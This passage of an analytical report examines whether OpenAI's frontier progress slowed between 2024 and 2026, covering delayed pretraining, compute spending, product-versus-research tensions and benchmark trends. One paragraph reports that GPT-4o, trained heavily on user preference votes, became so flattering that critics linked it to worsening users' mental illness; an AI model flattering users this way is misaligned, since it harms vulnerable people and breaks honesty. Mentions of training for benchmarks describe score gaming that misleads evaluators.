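gw proposes a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of accumulated research all at once. It also had far more chips than it had been able to use well. gw guesses that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra, enough time for a large training run of three or four months, and thinks METR's researchers should have treated this as the explanation to beat.

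The numbers make this plausible. OpenAI went from 0.91 with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 0.76 by November 2026 at the latest. A steady improvement of about 0.04 a year would have achieved the same result. That is nearly twice the rate before February 2026 and about a quarter of the rate afterwards. AI may still have contributed, but a backlog of delayed work would produce much the same acceleration.

The timing doesn't quite fit the usual story about Spud. thezvi sees pretraining improve from GPT-5.3 onwards, and OpenAI released the first GPT-5.3 model on 5 February, eleven weeks before GPT-5.5. OpenAI may have continued pretraining its old base for GPT-5.3, or GPT-5.3 may already have had a new base, perhaps the one behind Garlic. If it had a new base, The Next Web was wrong to call GPT-5.5 the first model with one. Both explanations are guesses from the published scores.

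### Two forecasts from autumn 2025

In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training couldn't keep growing so fast. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra a year later but hasn't published its training compute, so the prediction is still unconfirmed.

It was very probably right. At 40% of peak speed, a 95-day run the size of GPT-4.5's would take about 92,000 H100s. Even if many of the million-plus GPUs that Altman promised for the end of 2025 were older chips, OpenAI could easily have done a larger run. The company also names compute as one of the two main reasons for its progress in 2026. Lower perplexity alone doesn't prove that OpenAI used more compute, because better data and methods also lower perplexity, as they did for DeepSeek's V4-Flash.

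Josh You of Epoch AI made a more specific forecast, telling Transformer that there would be no new pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027. Such a run would need roughly 300,000 H100s, which was 60% of OpenAI's estimated stock at the start of 2025 but less than a third of the number Altman promised for the end of that year. A run of this size was therefore possible by 2026 if OpenAI could link enough chips together, but this doesn't show that anyone did one.

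OpenAI and Google haven't published training compute for GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 3, so You's forecast has no clear result either. Even a published total might not settle it, because the forecast was about pretraining. A laboratory could use 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for pretraining and the same amount for reinforcement learning, passing 10²⁷ in total without proving the forecast wrong.

In one sense, You's forecast predicted a slowdown. At the earlier growth rate of about fivefold a year, a 10²⁷ run should have come about nine months after GPT-4.5's, in the middle of 2025, but the forecast was that it would take more than two years.

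## Speed, reliability and cost: did product work displace frontier research?

Part of the slowdown claim was that OpenAI was late with its next frontier model because it put people and chips into making existing models faster, more reliable and cheaper. OpenAI did a lot of that work, and in December 2025 Altman ordered more of it. But some of the work also made research cheaper, so it can't all count as a diversion from frontier research.

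### Cheaper versions of GPT-4

OpenAI's next three main models after GPT-4 improved price and speed more than ability. TechRepublic's *OpenAI DevDay* lists GPT-4 Turbo's launch price as one cent per 1,000 input tokens and three cents per 1,000 output tokens, which OpenAI said was a third of GPT-4's input price and half its output price. A commenter in the forum thread *OpenAI releases GPT-4o, natively interfacing with text, voice* noted that GPT-4o halved the price again and that OpenAI claimed it was also twice as fast.

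The table gives launch prices per million tokens. The last column gives the cost of a hypothetical job with 750,000 input tokens and 250,000 output tokens.

| Model | Launch | Input | Output | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $30 | $60 | $37.50 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | $10 | $30 | $15.00 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | $5 | $15 | $7.50 |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | $0.15 | $0.60 | $0.26 |

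The job cost 80% less with GPT-4o than with GPT-4, which was released 14 months earlier. It cost 96% less with GPT-4o mini than with GPT-4o, but GPT-4o mini was a smaller and weaker model.

Speed mattered most for talking to ChatGPT aloud. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) says that GPT-4o can answer speech in 232 milliseconds at best and 320 on average, about as fast as a person in conversation. The older voice mode took 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. (The Decoder's *OpenAI's new multimodal GPT-4 omni combines text, vision and audio* mistakenly gives 232 milliseconds as the average.) On English text and code, OpenAI claimed only that GPT-4o matched GPT-4 Turbo.

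According to SemiAnalysis, GPT-4o came from a successful full-scale pretraining run. Epoch AI puts its training compute between 1 and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a range that includes the usual estimate for GPT-4, so OpenAI may have used about as much compute to train GPT-4o as GPT-4. The main benefits were a lower price, faster replies and the ability to handle sound and images, so someone who wanted a smarter model could fairly call it product work. But GPT-4o was more than OpenAI's most successful product release of 2024, because the company reportedly built o1, its most important research that year, on the same base.

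### How a smaller model saves money twice

A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, so a model half the size needs half the computation to write an answer. It is hard to keep the smaller model as good as the larger one. A laboratory can train it on more text than would be efficient if only training compute mattered, or distill it from a larger model, as OpenAI is thought to have done with GPT-4o mini. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4o mini took 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP, between a tenth and a fifth of its range for GPT-4o.

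More training can easily pay for itself. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens, is as good as one with 50 billion parameters trained on 6 trillion. (The figures are invented.) By the usual formula, training takes

6 × 100 billion × 2 trillion = 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

for the larger model and

6 × 50 billion × 6 trillion = 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

for the smaller one. The smaller model costs 6 × 10²³ FLOP more to train but saves 2 × 50 billion = 10¹¹ on every token it processes for users. It has made up the difference after 6 trillion tokens, which is 7,500 tokens for each of the 800 million people who were using ChatGPT every week in late 2025. A popular product gets through that quickly.

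The same saving applies to reinforcement learning, because the model has to write out a great many attempts. With a budget of 10²⁴ FLOP for writing attempts of 10,000 tokens each, a laboratory can afford

10²⁴ ÷ (2 × 200 billion × 10,000) = 250 million attempts

from a model with 200 billion parameters, or 1.25 billion attempts from one with 40 billion. Speed helps as well, since each training step has to wait for the attempts before it can adjust the model. DeepSeek's R1-Zero run took 10,400 steps in 198 hours, or about 69 seconds a step. If the model had taken twice as long to write its attempts, the run could have lasted up to 16 days instead of eight.

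When OpenAI made a GPT-4-class model cheaper for customers, it also made its own reasoning research cheaper. DeepSeek later did the same with sparse attention.

### Where OpenAI's computing budget went

If product work had displaced research at OpenAI, the company's spending might show it. Epoch AI broke down OpenAI's 2024 spending on cloud computing, using figures reported by The Information and the New York Times. OpenAI spent $3 billion on training and $1.8 billion on inference, and counted another $1 billion for research towards that year's costs. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI was spreading the research bill over two years, so the full amount was $2 billion. This brings the total for research and development, including training, to $5 billion.

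Final training runs took surprisingly little of it. The midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges for GPT-4.5 gave a cost of about $480 million. For the other models, Epoch AI gives ranges of training compute, and the middle of each range can be converted at the same $2.25 an hour for an H100 running at 40% of its peak speed. The results are rough:

| Use of compute in 2024 | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5's final run | $480 million | 7% |
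| Final runs of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, the o-series, Sora Turbo and others | $60 million | 1% |
| All other research and development | $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Inference | $1.8 billion | 26% |

The third row covers experiments, failed runs and models that OpenAI never released. It would include any earlier large attempt at Orion. Even at $1.2 billion, the top of its range, GPT-4.5's final run would have accounted for less than a quarter of the research and development total.

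OpenAI could therefore have paid for a second run of GPT-4.5's size by cutting its other research by about a tenth, without taking any chips away from its users. But a run with 100 times GPT-4's compute would have cost about $4 billion, roughly eight times as much as GPT-4.5's. To pay for it, OpenAI would have had to give up most of its other research, most of its users or some of both, so serving customers did compete with a model of that size.

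But customers also helped pay for research. OpenAI took in about $3.7 billion in 2024, roughly twice what it spent on inference. The difference, $1.9 billion, equaled 38% of its spending on research and development compute, though it also had to cover salaries and other costs. With fewer users, OpenAI would have needed fewer chips for inference, but it would also have had less revenue to spend on renting chips for research.

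All these figures are rough. They come from documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, so they include projections for the last quarter of the year. They also leave out Microsoft's spending on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

### A smaller share of a larger budget

Epoch AI cites a projection that OpenAI would spend about $9 billion on research and development in 2025, up 80% from $5 billion in 2024. If OpenAI was spreading its research costs over four years, the 2024 total would be $7 billion and the increase only 29%. In both cases, OpenAI was spending more on research in the year when people complained that it had turned into a product company.

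The complaint could still be true of research's *share* of the budget. One estimate that Transformer cites is that inference took 44% of OpenAI's compute. If that held for the whole of 2025, the two years would compare like this:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | $5 billion | $9 billion |
| Inference | $1.8 billion | $7 billion |
| Share for research and development | 74% | 56% |

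The second column is only an illustration, because it combines two estimates that weren't designed to be used together. In it, research's share of the budget falls by 18 percentage points, but research spending still rises by $4 billion. An employee who asked for chips and didn't get them might well say that products were crowding out research, while an executive looking at total research spending could truthfully deny it.

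In explaining a late base model, the amount of compute spent on research matters more than research's share of the total, because a training run needs a certain number of chips regardless of how many the company uses elsewhere. But a rise in research compute doesn't show that pretraining got more, since nearly all the extra money could have gone to reinforcement learning. OpenAI hasn't published how it divided research compute between the two.

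### The code red

On 1 December 2025, 13 days after Google announced Gemini 3 Pro, Altman sent his staff a memo declaring a "code red". He called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). According to the Wall Street Journal, as cited in an Associated Press story in Newsday, Altman wanted ChatGPT to be faster, more reliable and better tailored to each user. Several other projects would have to wait, including Pulse (a personal assistant), advertising, and agents that help people with shopping or their health.

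A week later the Journal published a longer account, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), which the Indian newspaper Mint reprinted. It reports that Altman also wanted to pause side projects such as the video generator Sora for eight weeks. It describes him as using the memo to take a side in a dispute within the company over whether to put popularity with ordinary users or "its quest for research greatness" first.

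More of the Journal's article appears in a blog post by Low (2025), *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, and Sarah Friar, its finance chief, had pushed for more resources for ChatGPT. Simo also wanted it to be faster and more reliable. Researchers cared more about the most advanced technology, which did less for users of the basic chatbot. Reasoning models, for example, were good at hard problems but too slow for drafting an email. A spokeswoman denied that the two aims conflicted.

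The Journal's description of GPT-4o shows why researchers might have been unhappy. ChatGPT regularly shows users two answers and asks which they prefer, and OpenAI used these choices to train GPT-4o. People who worked on the model said early versions trained heavily on them were hardly better on OpenAI's own tests of science and reasoning. Those versions did far better than expected on the voting site LM Arena, and use of ChatGPT rose noticeably. But the same training helped make GPT-4o so flattering that critics accused it of worsening some users' mental illness. In the code red memo, Altman asked for "better use of user signals" and said OpenAI should be at the top of LM Arena.

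So pleasing users did compete with raising capability, at least in post-training. It's much less clear that the code red delayed a frontier model. None of the projects on the Journal's list was a new language model. The closest was Sora, an advanced video model, but OpenAI had built it separately from the GPT series. Altman also planned to end the code red after another release in January, with better images, speed and personality. A two-month pause could have slowed work on the next base model a little, but GPT-5.5 came out less than five months after the memo. The memo also came too late to explain why OpenAI had no such model in 2024 or for most of 2025.

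### GPT-5.2 and the choice of coding over writing

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days after the memo. Simo told reporters that the company had been working on it "for many months", and that the code red had helped but wasn't the reason for releasing it that week. Fortune reports that outside testers had the model for several weeks before its release, so OpenAI must have had a working version before Altman sent the memo.

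Competition seems to have sped up the release of GPT-5.2 rather than delayed it. According to the Journal, some employees asked for more time to improve the model, but executives overruled them. Users may have got a less finished model as a result.

OpenAI favoured capability over general appeal with GPT-5.2, although it was supposedly putting popularity first. The model's biggest gains were in professional work. It scored about 71% on GDPval, compared with 38.8% for GPT-5. On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software repair, it scored 55.6%, almost five points more than GPT-5.1 had a month earlier. In January 2026 Altman said that OpenAI had put coding and reasoning ahead of the quality of the model's writing. Ordinary ChatGPT users notice bad writing much sooner than they notice a better score on software repair.

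(It had favoured *commercially useful* capability, though. Simo and other executives were trying to win back programmers and businesses from Anthropic, and a model that is good at coding serves both research and sales.)

The Information reported that GPT-5.2 was the model code-named Garlic. The day before the launch, Altman seemed to confirm this by posting a video of himself cooking with a lot of garlic. Aidan Clark, who led research on training, said OpenAI had made improvements everywhere, including in pretraining. This is consistent with at least some continued pretraining, but OpenAI's later perplexity figures suggest that GPT-5.2's base was still not much better than GPT-4's.

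### The research that did lose resources

The strongest evidence that product work displaced research at OpenAI comes from a February 2026 Financial Times report, reprinted in The Irish Times as *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). Ten current and former employees said that the company had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. Researchers had to apply to senior executives for computing credits. In the months before the report, those who didn't work on language models often got none, or too few to test their ideas. The teams behind Sora and DALL-E, an image generator, felt neglected.

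Jerry Tworek, who had led work on reasoning, left in January. He wanted to study continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data without forgetting what it already knows. People close to him said that OpenAI's leaders had refused his requests for more staff and computing power, and that he was in a stand-off with Pachocki, the chief scientist. Others familiar with the dispute said that Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's approach and thought the existing kind of language model was more promising. That sounds like a scientific disagreement about how to allocate computing power, so it would be misleading to treat his departure as evidence that product work won out over research.

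Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected the whole account, saying that long-term, foundational research still took up most of the company's compute and investment. Epoch AI's figures for 2024 are consistent with this if "foundational" covers all research and development, but the employees meant something much narrower. One person said OpenAI treated language models as an engineering problem and got big gains by scaling up compute, algorithms and data.

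The people the Financial Times interviewed said OpenAI was taking resources away from alternatives to its main language models. Even if they are right, this gives little support to the claim that releases slowed down. The shift would tend to bring the next GPT forward, even if it meant OpenAI missed a discovery that would have mattered more in ten years.

### Closing Sora

OpenAI went further in March 2026, when it decided to close Sora. Greg Brockman explained the decision in an April interview with Kantrowitz, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. He said OpenAI didn't have enough compute even for its two priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that could solve hard problems. Sora's models belonged to "a different branch of the tech tree" from the GPT series, he said, and developing both was too hard while compute was limited. OpenAI kept its image generator, which it had built on the GPT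 architecture, and continued some Sora research for robotics.

In this case, OpenAI gave up a consumer product, Sora, partly to free compute for its next models. Sora had used enough compute for this to matter. Epoch AI estimates that training Sora Turbo, the 2024 version, took between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP. The upper end is about a third of the rough estimate for GPT-4.5. No comparable public estimate exists for the compute used to generate users' videos.

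The decision to close Sora was also about money. ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026) reports that in March OpenAI moved computing power from Sora to its programming agent, Codex, which is also a product. A New York Times article, reprinted as DT Next's *High-wire act*, describes the closure as part of a shift towards coding tools that OpenAI could sell to businesses before going public. The chips may have been used to train the next model, run Codex for customers, or both.

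Brockman gave a reason the distinction between product work and research had become less important. OpenAI's models had done very well in programming competitions but had never worked on a large, messy, real codebase. From around mid-2025, he said, a team looked for the kinds of mess the models hadn't encountered and built training data and environments from them. This was product work in that it made Codex more useful, but it was also reinforcement learning.

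### What Altman admitted

In the August 2026 TIME cover story *Inside OpenAI's Reboot*, Heath asked OpenAI's leaders what had gone wrong. Altman admitted to "some missteps as a company" (quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset*, 2026). He named product direction and added that "specifically on pretraining in research, we fell behind where we wanted to be."

This is OpenAI's clearest confirmation that its pretraining had fallen behind. Altman mentioned both failures but didn't say that one had caused the other. His words fit at least three explanations.

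One explanation is that products crowded out pretraining. The best evidence comes from another Wall Street Journal article, reprinted in Mint as *How OpenAI lost its AI crown*. It reports that OpenAI spent precious computing resources on projects that flopped, including Sora, and that Simo later told staff the company had lost its way chasing "side quests" and fallen behind Anthropic in research and product. But if OpenAI had taken people and chips from research to build better products, its products should have been ahead, and Altman said they were behind too. Codex, the product that mattered most, was neglected. Many programmers found its first public version slow and clunky, and executives were busy with other problems. The explanation doesn't fit the budget well either, because research spending was growing and a training run of GPT-4.5's size needed only a small part of it.

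Another explanation is that reasoning research crowded out pretraining. Altman came close to saying this in his Reddit answer of October 2024. The Journal reports that Pachocki, who became chief scientist that year, pushed hard for reasoning models as the gains from scaling showed some signs of slowing. This fits the rising research budget, since money for reasoning experiments counts as research. Reasoning also gave much better returns at the time, so OpenAI could have chosen sensibly in 2024 and still regretted the effect on pretraining two years later.

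The two failures may also have had nothing to do with each other. OpenAI had trained its reasoning models on competition problems, according to the Journal, while Anthropic aimed at the tasks businesses actually had. That explains why Codex disappointed people, but it wouldn't make a pretraining run go wrong. The technical trouble with pretraining that The Information reported would explain the other half. Brockman's account also suggests that OpenAI was trying. He told Kantrowitz that for the past 18 months, or since about October 2024, he had spent most of his effort on the chips and software for big training runs. He described Spud, the model that became GPT-5.5, as "a new base, as a new pretrain". (That makes GPT-5.5's new base documented. The claim that it was the first since GPT-4.5 is still only reported.)

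The last two explanations together seem most likely. OpenAI put reasoning first, and the pretraining it still did went badly. If its president was spending most of his time on large training runs, the company hadn't abandoned pretraining to work on ChatGPT, although he could have been making up for earlier neglect.

Commercial pressure probably still played a part by shortening the time between releases. A former employee told the Financial Times that companies wanted to have the best model every quarter. GPT-4.5 launched about nine months after its final training run began. A company that needs a better model within three months can get one through more post-training on a base it already has, and will be tempted to keep putting off the larger run, as Epoch AI thinks happened with GPT-5. If so, competition for customers affected frontier research by favouring the kind that produced results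 sooner.

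## Did capability gains slow while new base models were delayed?

Benchmark scores rose faster in 2024 and 2025 than before, even though the base models behind most of OpenAI's products hardly improved from GPT-4 to the end of 2025. Late base models therefore do not seem to have held back the whole frontier. However, the size of the speed-up depends heavily on the dates compared, and the gains may be narrower than the scores suggest.

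### How the index works

A single benchmark is little use over several years, because models soon go from failing nearly all of it to passing nearly all of it. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this by joining more than 50 benchmarks together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, puts models and benchmarks on one scale. Each model has a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and the expected score is

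score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2. A model at 130 should score 12%, one at 140 should score 50%, and one at 150 should score 88%. On an easier benchmark with a difficulty of 110, the first two models would get 98% and just under 100%, so that benchmark could barely tell them apart. (The figures are invented.)

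Software finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the published scores, which is possible because many models have scores on several of the same benchmarks. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark scores per model and sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The numbers therefore mean nothing on their own, but a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, so rates of improvement can be compared.

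Each score has an uncertainty interval, which Epoch AI calculates by refitting the index on resampled data. A wide interval means the score depends a lot on which test results happened to be available. In an edition with data up to December 2025, GPT-4's interval runs from 114.6 to 132.7. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval in that edition because their scores are fixed by definition. The intervals don't account for errors that affect the whole scale, such as companies training their models for the tests.

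### Two rates from one table

In the same edition, Epoch AI gives GPT-4 (March 2023) 125.8, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) 130.0 and GPT-5 (August 2025) 150.0. The two rates are

(130.0 − 125.8) ÷ 1.27 years ≈ 3.3 points a year

(150.0 − 130.0) ÷ 1.13 years ≈ 17.7 points a year

which looks like a fivefold acceleration. It's too good to be true. If GPT-4's real score were at the bottom of its interval, the first rate would be 12 points a year, and if it were at the top, the best models would have got slightly worse.

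The choice of dates matters as much. GPT-4 was seven points ahead of GPT-3.5 when it came out, so any period that starts with GPT-4 leaves out a big jump and looks slow. o1 came only six months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored 12 points higher. Splitting the period at o1 moves that jump from the second half to the first:

| Where the two periods meet | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
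|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 3.3 | 17.7 | 5.4 |
| o1, December 2024 | 9.3 | 12.1 | 1.3 |
| Epoch AI's fitted break, April 2024 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.9 |

Whether gains appear to slow from one calendar year to the next can depend on the date of a single release. In the September 2026 edition, the best score rose by 16.5 points in 2024 and by 12.4 in 2025. The 2024 gain includes o1, which OpenAI released on 17 December. If OpenAI had released it three weeks later, the gains would have been 10.4 points in 2024 and 18.4 in 2025.

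The last row of the table is the most trustworthy because it doesn't depend on two or three chosen models. Epoch AI took the 17 models that had set a new best score since December 2021 and fitted two connected straight lines to their scores over time. In the best fit, the lines met on 8 April 2024, and scores rose about 90% faster after that date than before it. When Epoch AI repeated the analysis on resampled data, the later growth rate was between 1.3 and 3.1 times the earlier one in 90% of the resamples. Two lines beat one in 80 to 90% of the resamples, depending on the statistical criterion.

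That is good but not overwhelming evidence of a speed-up. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that its method for detecting accelerations, which also tested for a single break, produced many false positives on synthetic data.

The April 2024 break also comes five months before the first reasoning model, so reasoning models can't have caused a change that began then. The break is probably that early because the method required the two lines to meet. If scores jumped in September 2024, a method that doesn't allow jumps would spread the rise over several months, which moves the break earlier.

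In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. It tested each candidate curve by how well the curve predicted later results that hadn't been used to fit it. Separate lines predicted best, and they showed a one-off jump for reasoning models, then growth two to three times as fast as for non-reasoning models. The result held when Epoch AI filled in daily values between releases so that more frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress.

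With data from September 2026, Epoch AI puts the two rates at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others.

### Gains on old base models

The index also shows how far companies got without training a new base model from scratch. These are scores from the September 2026 edition:

| Base | Start | End | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's V3-Base (documented) | V3, 133.1 | R1, 139.7 | 6.6 |
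| V3-Base with continued pretraining (documented) | V3, 133.1 | V3.2, 146.5 | 13.4 |
| GPT-4o (reported) | GPT-4o, 128.8 | o1, 142.7 | 13.9 |
| GPT-4o (reported) | GPT-4o, 128.8 | GPT-5, 150.0 | 21.2 |

DeepSeek released R1 less than a month after V3, so the 6.6-point gain comes almost entirely from post-training and longer answers. From V3 to V3.2, DeepSeek's models gained 13.4 points in just over 11 months, or about 14 a year, the same rate as the frontier.

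New base models brought smaller gains at first. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6, almost nine points more than GPT-4o but five fewer than o1, which had come out ten weeks earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored less than three points more than V3.2. Neither result is a fair test of what a new base can do, because GPT-4.5 had no comparable reasoning training and V3.2 had benefited from a year of post-training research on the old base. DeepSeek's August 2026 update of V4-Pro, probably on the same new base, added almost six more points.

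### How long each leader lasted

GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 leaders between then and June 2026, and they stayed on top for a median of about seven weeks. The longest leads after GPT-4's were these:

| Model | Took the lead | Days on top |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 98 |
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 96 |
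| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 84 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 61 |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 58 |

The three longest gaps between new top-scoring models came one after another, from June 2024 to March 2025, and the reports of a slowdown appeared in the middle of that period. New leaders were scarce then, but each scored much higher than the last. The best score rose from 130.0 to 136.6 with o1-mini and then to 142.7 with o1.

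GPT-5 was almost 24 points ahead of GPT-4, more than three times GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5, but only 2.5 points ahead of o3-pro, which people had been using for two months. Epoch AI also found dramatic improvements both from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5, using benchmarks that were prominent at each time.

Lead changes are a poor measure of speed on their own, because they become more frequent whenever another company catches up. Epoch AI also counts a change of leader however small the new leader's margin. In the edition it used for this count, GPT-5.5 Pro still led Claude Fable 5 by 0.3 points. By September, after a refit, Fable 5 led by 0.8 points.

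### A second measure: METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon uses different tasks and a different unit. METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert. For each AI model it then fits a curve to the results, usually of the form

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance that the model completes a task, t the time the task takes a person, and b how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. The 50% horizon is h, since p is one half when t equals h.

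According to data published by Epoch AI, the horizon on METR's original tasks was 5.4 minutes for GPT-4, 19 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 137 minutes for GPT-5. It doubled about every 258 days between the first two models and about every 144 days between the last two, or 1.8 times as fast. This is a much smaller speed-up than on the index, where the ratio for the same three models was 5.4. Across the full series, Epoch AI found that progress on METR's measure sped up by 40%, starting in October 2024, compared with about 90% for the index.

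METR originally estimated that models' time horizons doubled about every seven months. In January 2026, using a new set of tasks, it found that they doubled every 89 days for models released since 2024. METR (2026) explains that some of this difference came from remeasuring old models. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper without any new model. METR corrected its figures again in March 2026, lowering recent models' horizons by up to 20%, which is only about a month of progress at a doubling every 89 days.

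The bigger limitation is that METR has few very long tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Even for Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, the confidence interval on the original tasks ran from under two hours to over 20 hours. The time horizon is therefore useful for 2024 and most of 2025 but of little use for the best models of 2026.

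Both measures show that progress sped up, but by different amounts. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points roughly matched one doubling of METR's horizon. By that conversion, 8.3 points a year would equal a doubling every 7.2 months, and 15.5 points a year would equal one every 3.9 months. But both measures rely heavily on programming, so their agreement is weak evidence that models improved at everything else.

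### Were the gains broad?

The best evidence for doubt comes from Epoch AI's own April 2026 study, which found acceleration in three of four measures: the index, METR's horizon and a set of mathematics tests. All three lean towards mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. The fourth measure, a programming benchmark called WeirdML V2, showed steady progress but no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that companies had not been training for.

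Software can mark WeirdML V2 as well, though, so easy checking can't be the whole explanation. Whether a test resembles the training tasks probably matters more. WeirdML V2 also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change could easily fail to show up in them. Progress on the benchmark didn't slow, so its results don't support the claim of a slowdown.

There is some evidence that models improved on tasks whose answers software can't check. On GDPval, where human graders judge professional work, OpenAI's score rose from 38.8% with GPT-5 to 84.9% with GPT-5.5, less than nine months later. GDPval is OpenAI's own test, but the increase is hard to explain by gains in mathematics alone.

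Factual knowledge is the clearest exception because it depended more on larger base models, as the results for GPT-4.5 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro showed. GPT-4.5 scores four points below the small reasoning model o3-mini on the index. o3-mini was far better at competition mathematics, but GPT-4.5 was better on knowledge in many languages and on freelance programming jobs. An index with more tests in those last two areas would have ranked GPT-4.5 higher and would probably have shown a smaller speed-up after o1.

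Epoch AI's *Data Insights* shows how much a recent model's ability can vary by field. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, but its results matched those expected of a model at 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower overall, at 164, but higher in software engineering, at 167. At 14 points a year, a four-point difference equals about three and a half months of progress. Mathematics and software engineering both have checkable answers, so the gap between mathematics and a field like writing could be much wider.

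#### Training for the test

Epoch AI acknowledges that a company can raise a benchmark score without making its model much more useful, and suspects that developers of open models do this more aggressively than others. The forum post *General capability* argues that models shape the benchmarks meant to measure them. It also questions whether equal distances on the index represent equal steps in ability, since those distances depend on the statistical model's assumptions.

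Epoch AI runs some tests itself and uses independent leaderboards, which prevents companies from reporting only their good results, but companies can still train for the tests. If scores weren't inflated before the acceleration, inflation would have to make up nearly half of each later year's gain to explain the rise from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. That is possible, because reinforcement learning on tasks that resemble benchmarks became common around when growth sped up. But METR's separate tasks also showed a speed-up, though a smaller one, so inflated scores are unlikely to explain all of the acceleration.

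#### The price of longer answers

Many scores in the index come from models running at high reasoning effort. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for instance, was allowed 64,000 tokens of reasoning. Some of the apparent progress therefore comes from using more computation for each answer, and customers who want quick, cheap replies don't benefit from that part.

That can't be the whole explanation, because smaller models soon caught up. GPT-5 mini scored 145.9 in August 2025, three points more than o1 had eight months earlier. GPT-5 also needed far fewer output tokens than o3. DeepSeek's March 2025 update of V3, an ordinary chat model, scored four points more than the original had three months earlier. That put it within a point of GPT-4.5, although DeepSeek had used only a very small fraction of GPT-4.5's training compute.

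In 2026, models also got better at tasks they had to do without writing out any reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, another forum post, estimates that when Astra has to answer immediately, it succeeds on half of tasks that take people about 15 to 40 minutes. Before testing Astra, the researchers had expected, based on data up to April 2026, that models would pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 by the end of the decade. Astra came out after OpenAI had gone back to new base models, so this result can't show how much the gains of 2025 depended on long answers.

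#### Reliability

Most businesses would not leave a model unsupervised on a task it finishes only half the time. METR also calculates an 80% horizon, which is much shorter. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of 70 minutes. Putting both figures into METR's curve gives a slope of b ≈ 0.59, which implies that the model would fail about 7% of tasks that take a person ten minutes.

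The headline number overstates how reliable these models were, but reliability was also improving, only later. On METR's original tasks, o1 completed 39-minute tasks only half the time. Fourteen months later, Opus 4.6 could complete 70-minute tasks 80% of the time. The old and new task sets aren't strictly comparable, but the results fit a lag of about a year better than a standstill.

### What a plateau would have looked like

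The slowdown reports of late 2024 gave no forecast on this scale, which didn't exist yet, so the forecasts here are rough estimates of what they implied. If progress had stopped in November 2024, the best score would have stayed at o1-mini's 136.6. A milder forecast is that models would keep improving at the earlier rate of non-reasoning models. The third column below shows this forecast by extending the line Epoch AI fitted to those models up to GPT-4.5.

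| Date | Progress stops | Old rate continues | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | 136.6 | 138.4 | 150.0 (GPT-5) |
| 11 December 2025 | 136.6 | 140.6 | 155.1 (GPT-5.2 Pro) |
| 3 September 2026 | 136.6 | 145.2 | 166 (GPT-6 Astra) |

At the old rate, the frontier would have reached GPT-5's score in about mid-2027. Both forecasts were badly wrong by August 2025, more than eight months before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with its new base model.

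These forecasts don't represent everyone who was pessimistic in 2024. Many pessimists were talking about pretraining, and the slow line fits what they said. It rises only six points a year, and GPT-4.5, with about 12 times GPT-4's compute, scored only two points above it. Any who assumed that the whole frontier would move at the pace of its base models were mistaken, but that was easier to believe in November 2024, when the only reasoning models on sale were o1-preview and o1-mini.

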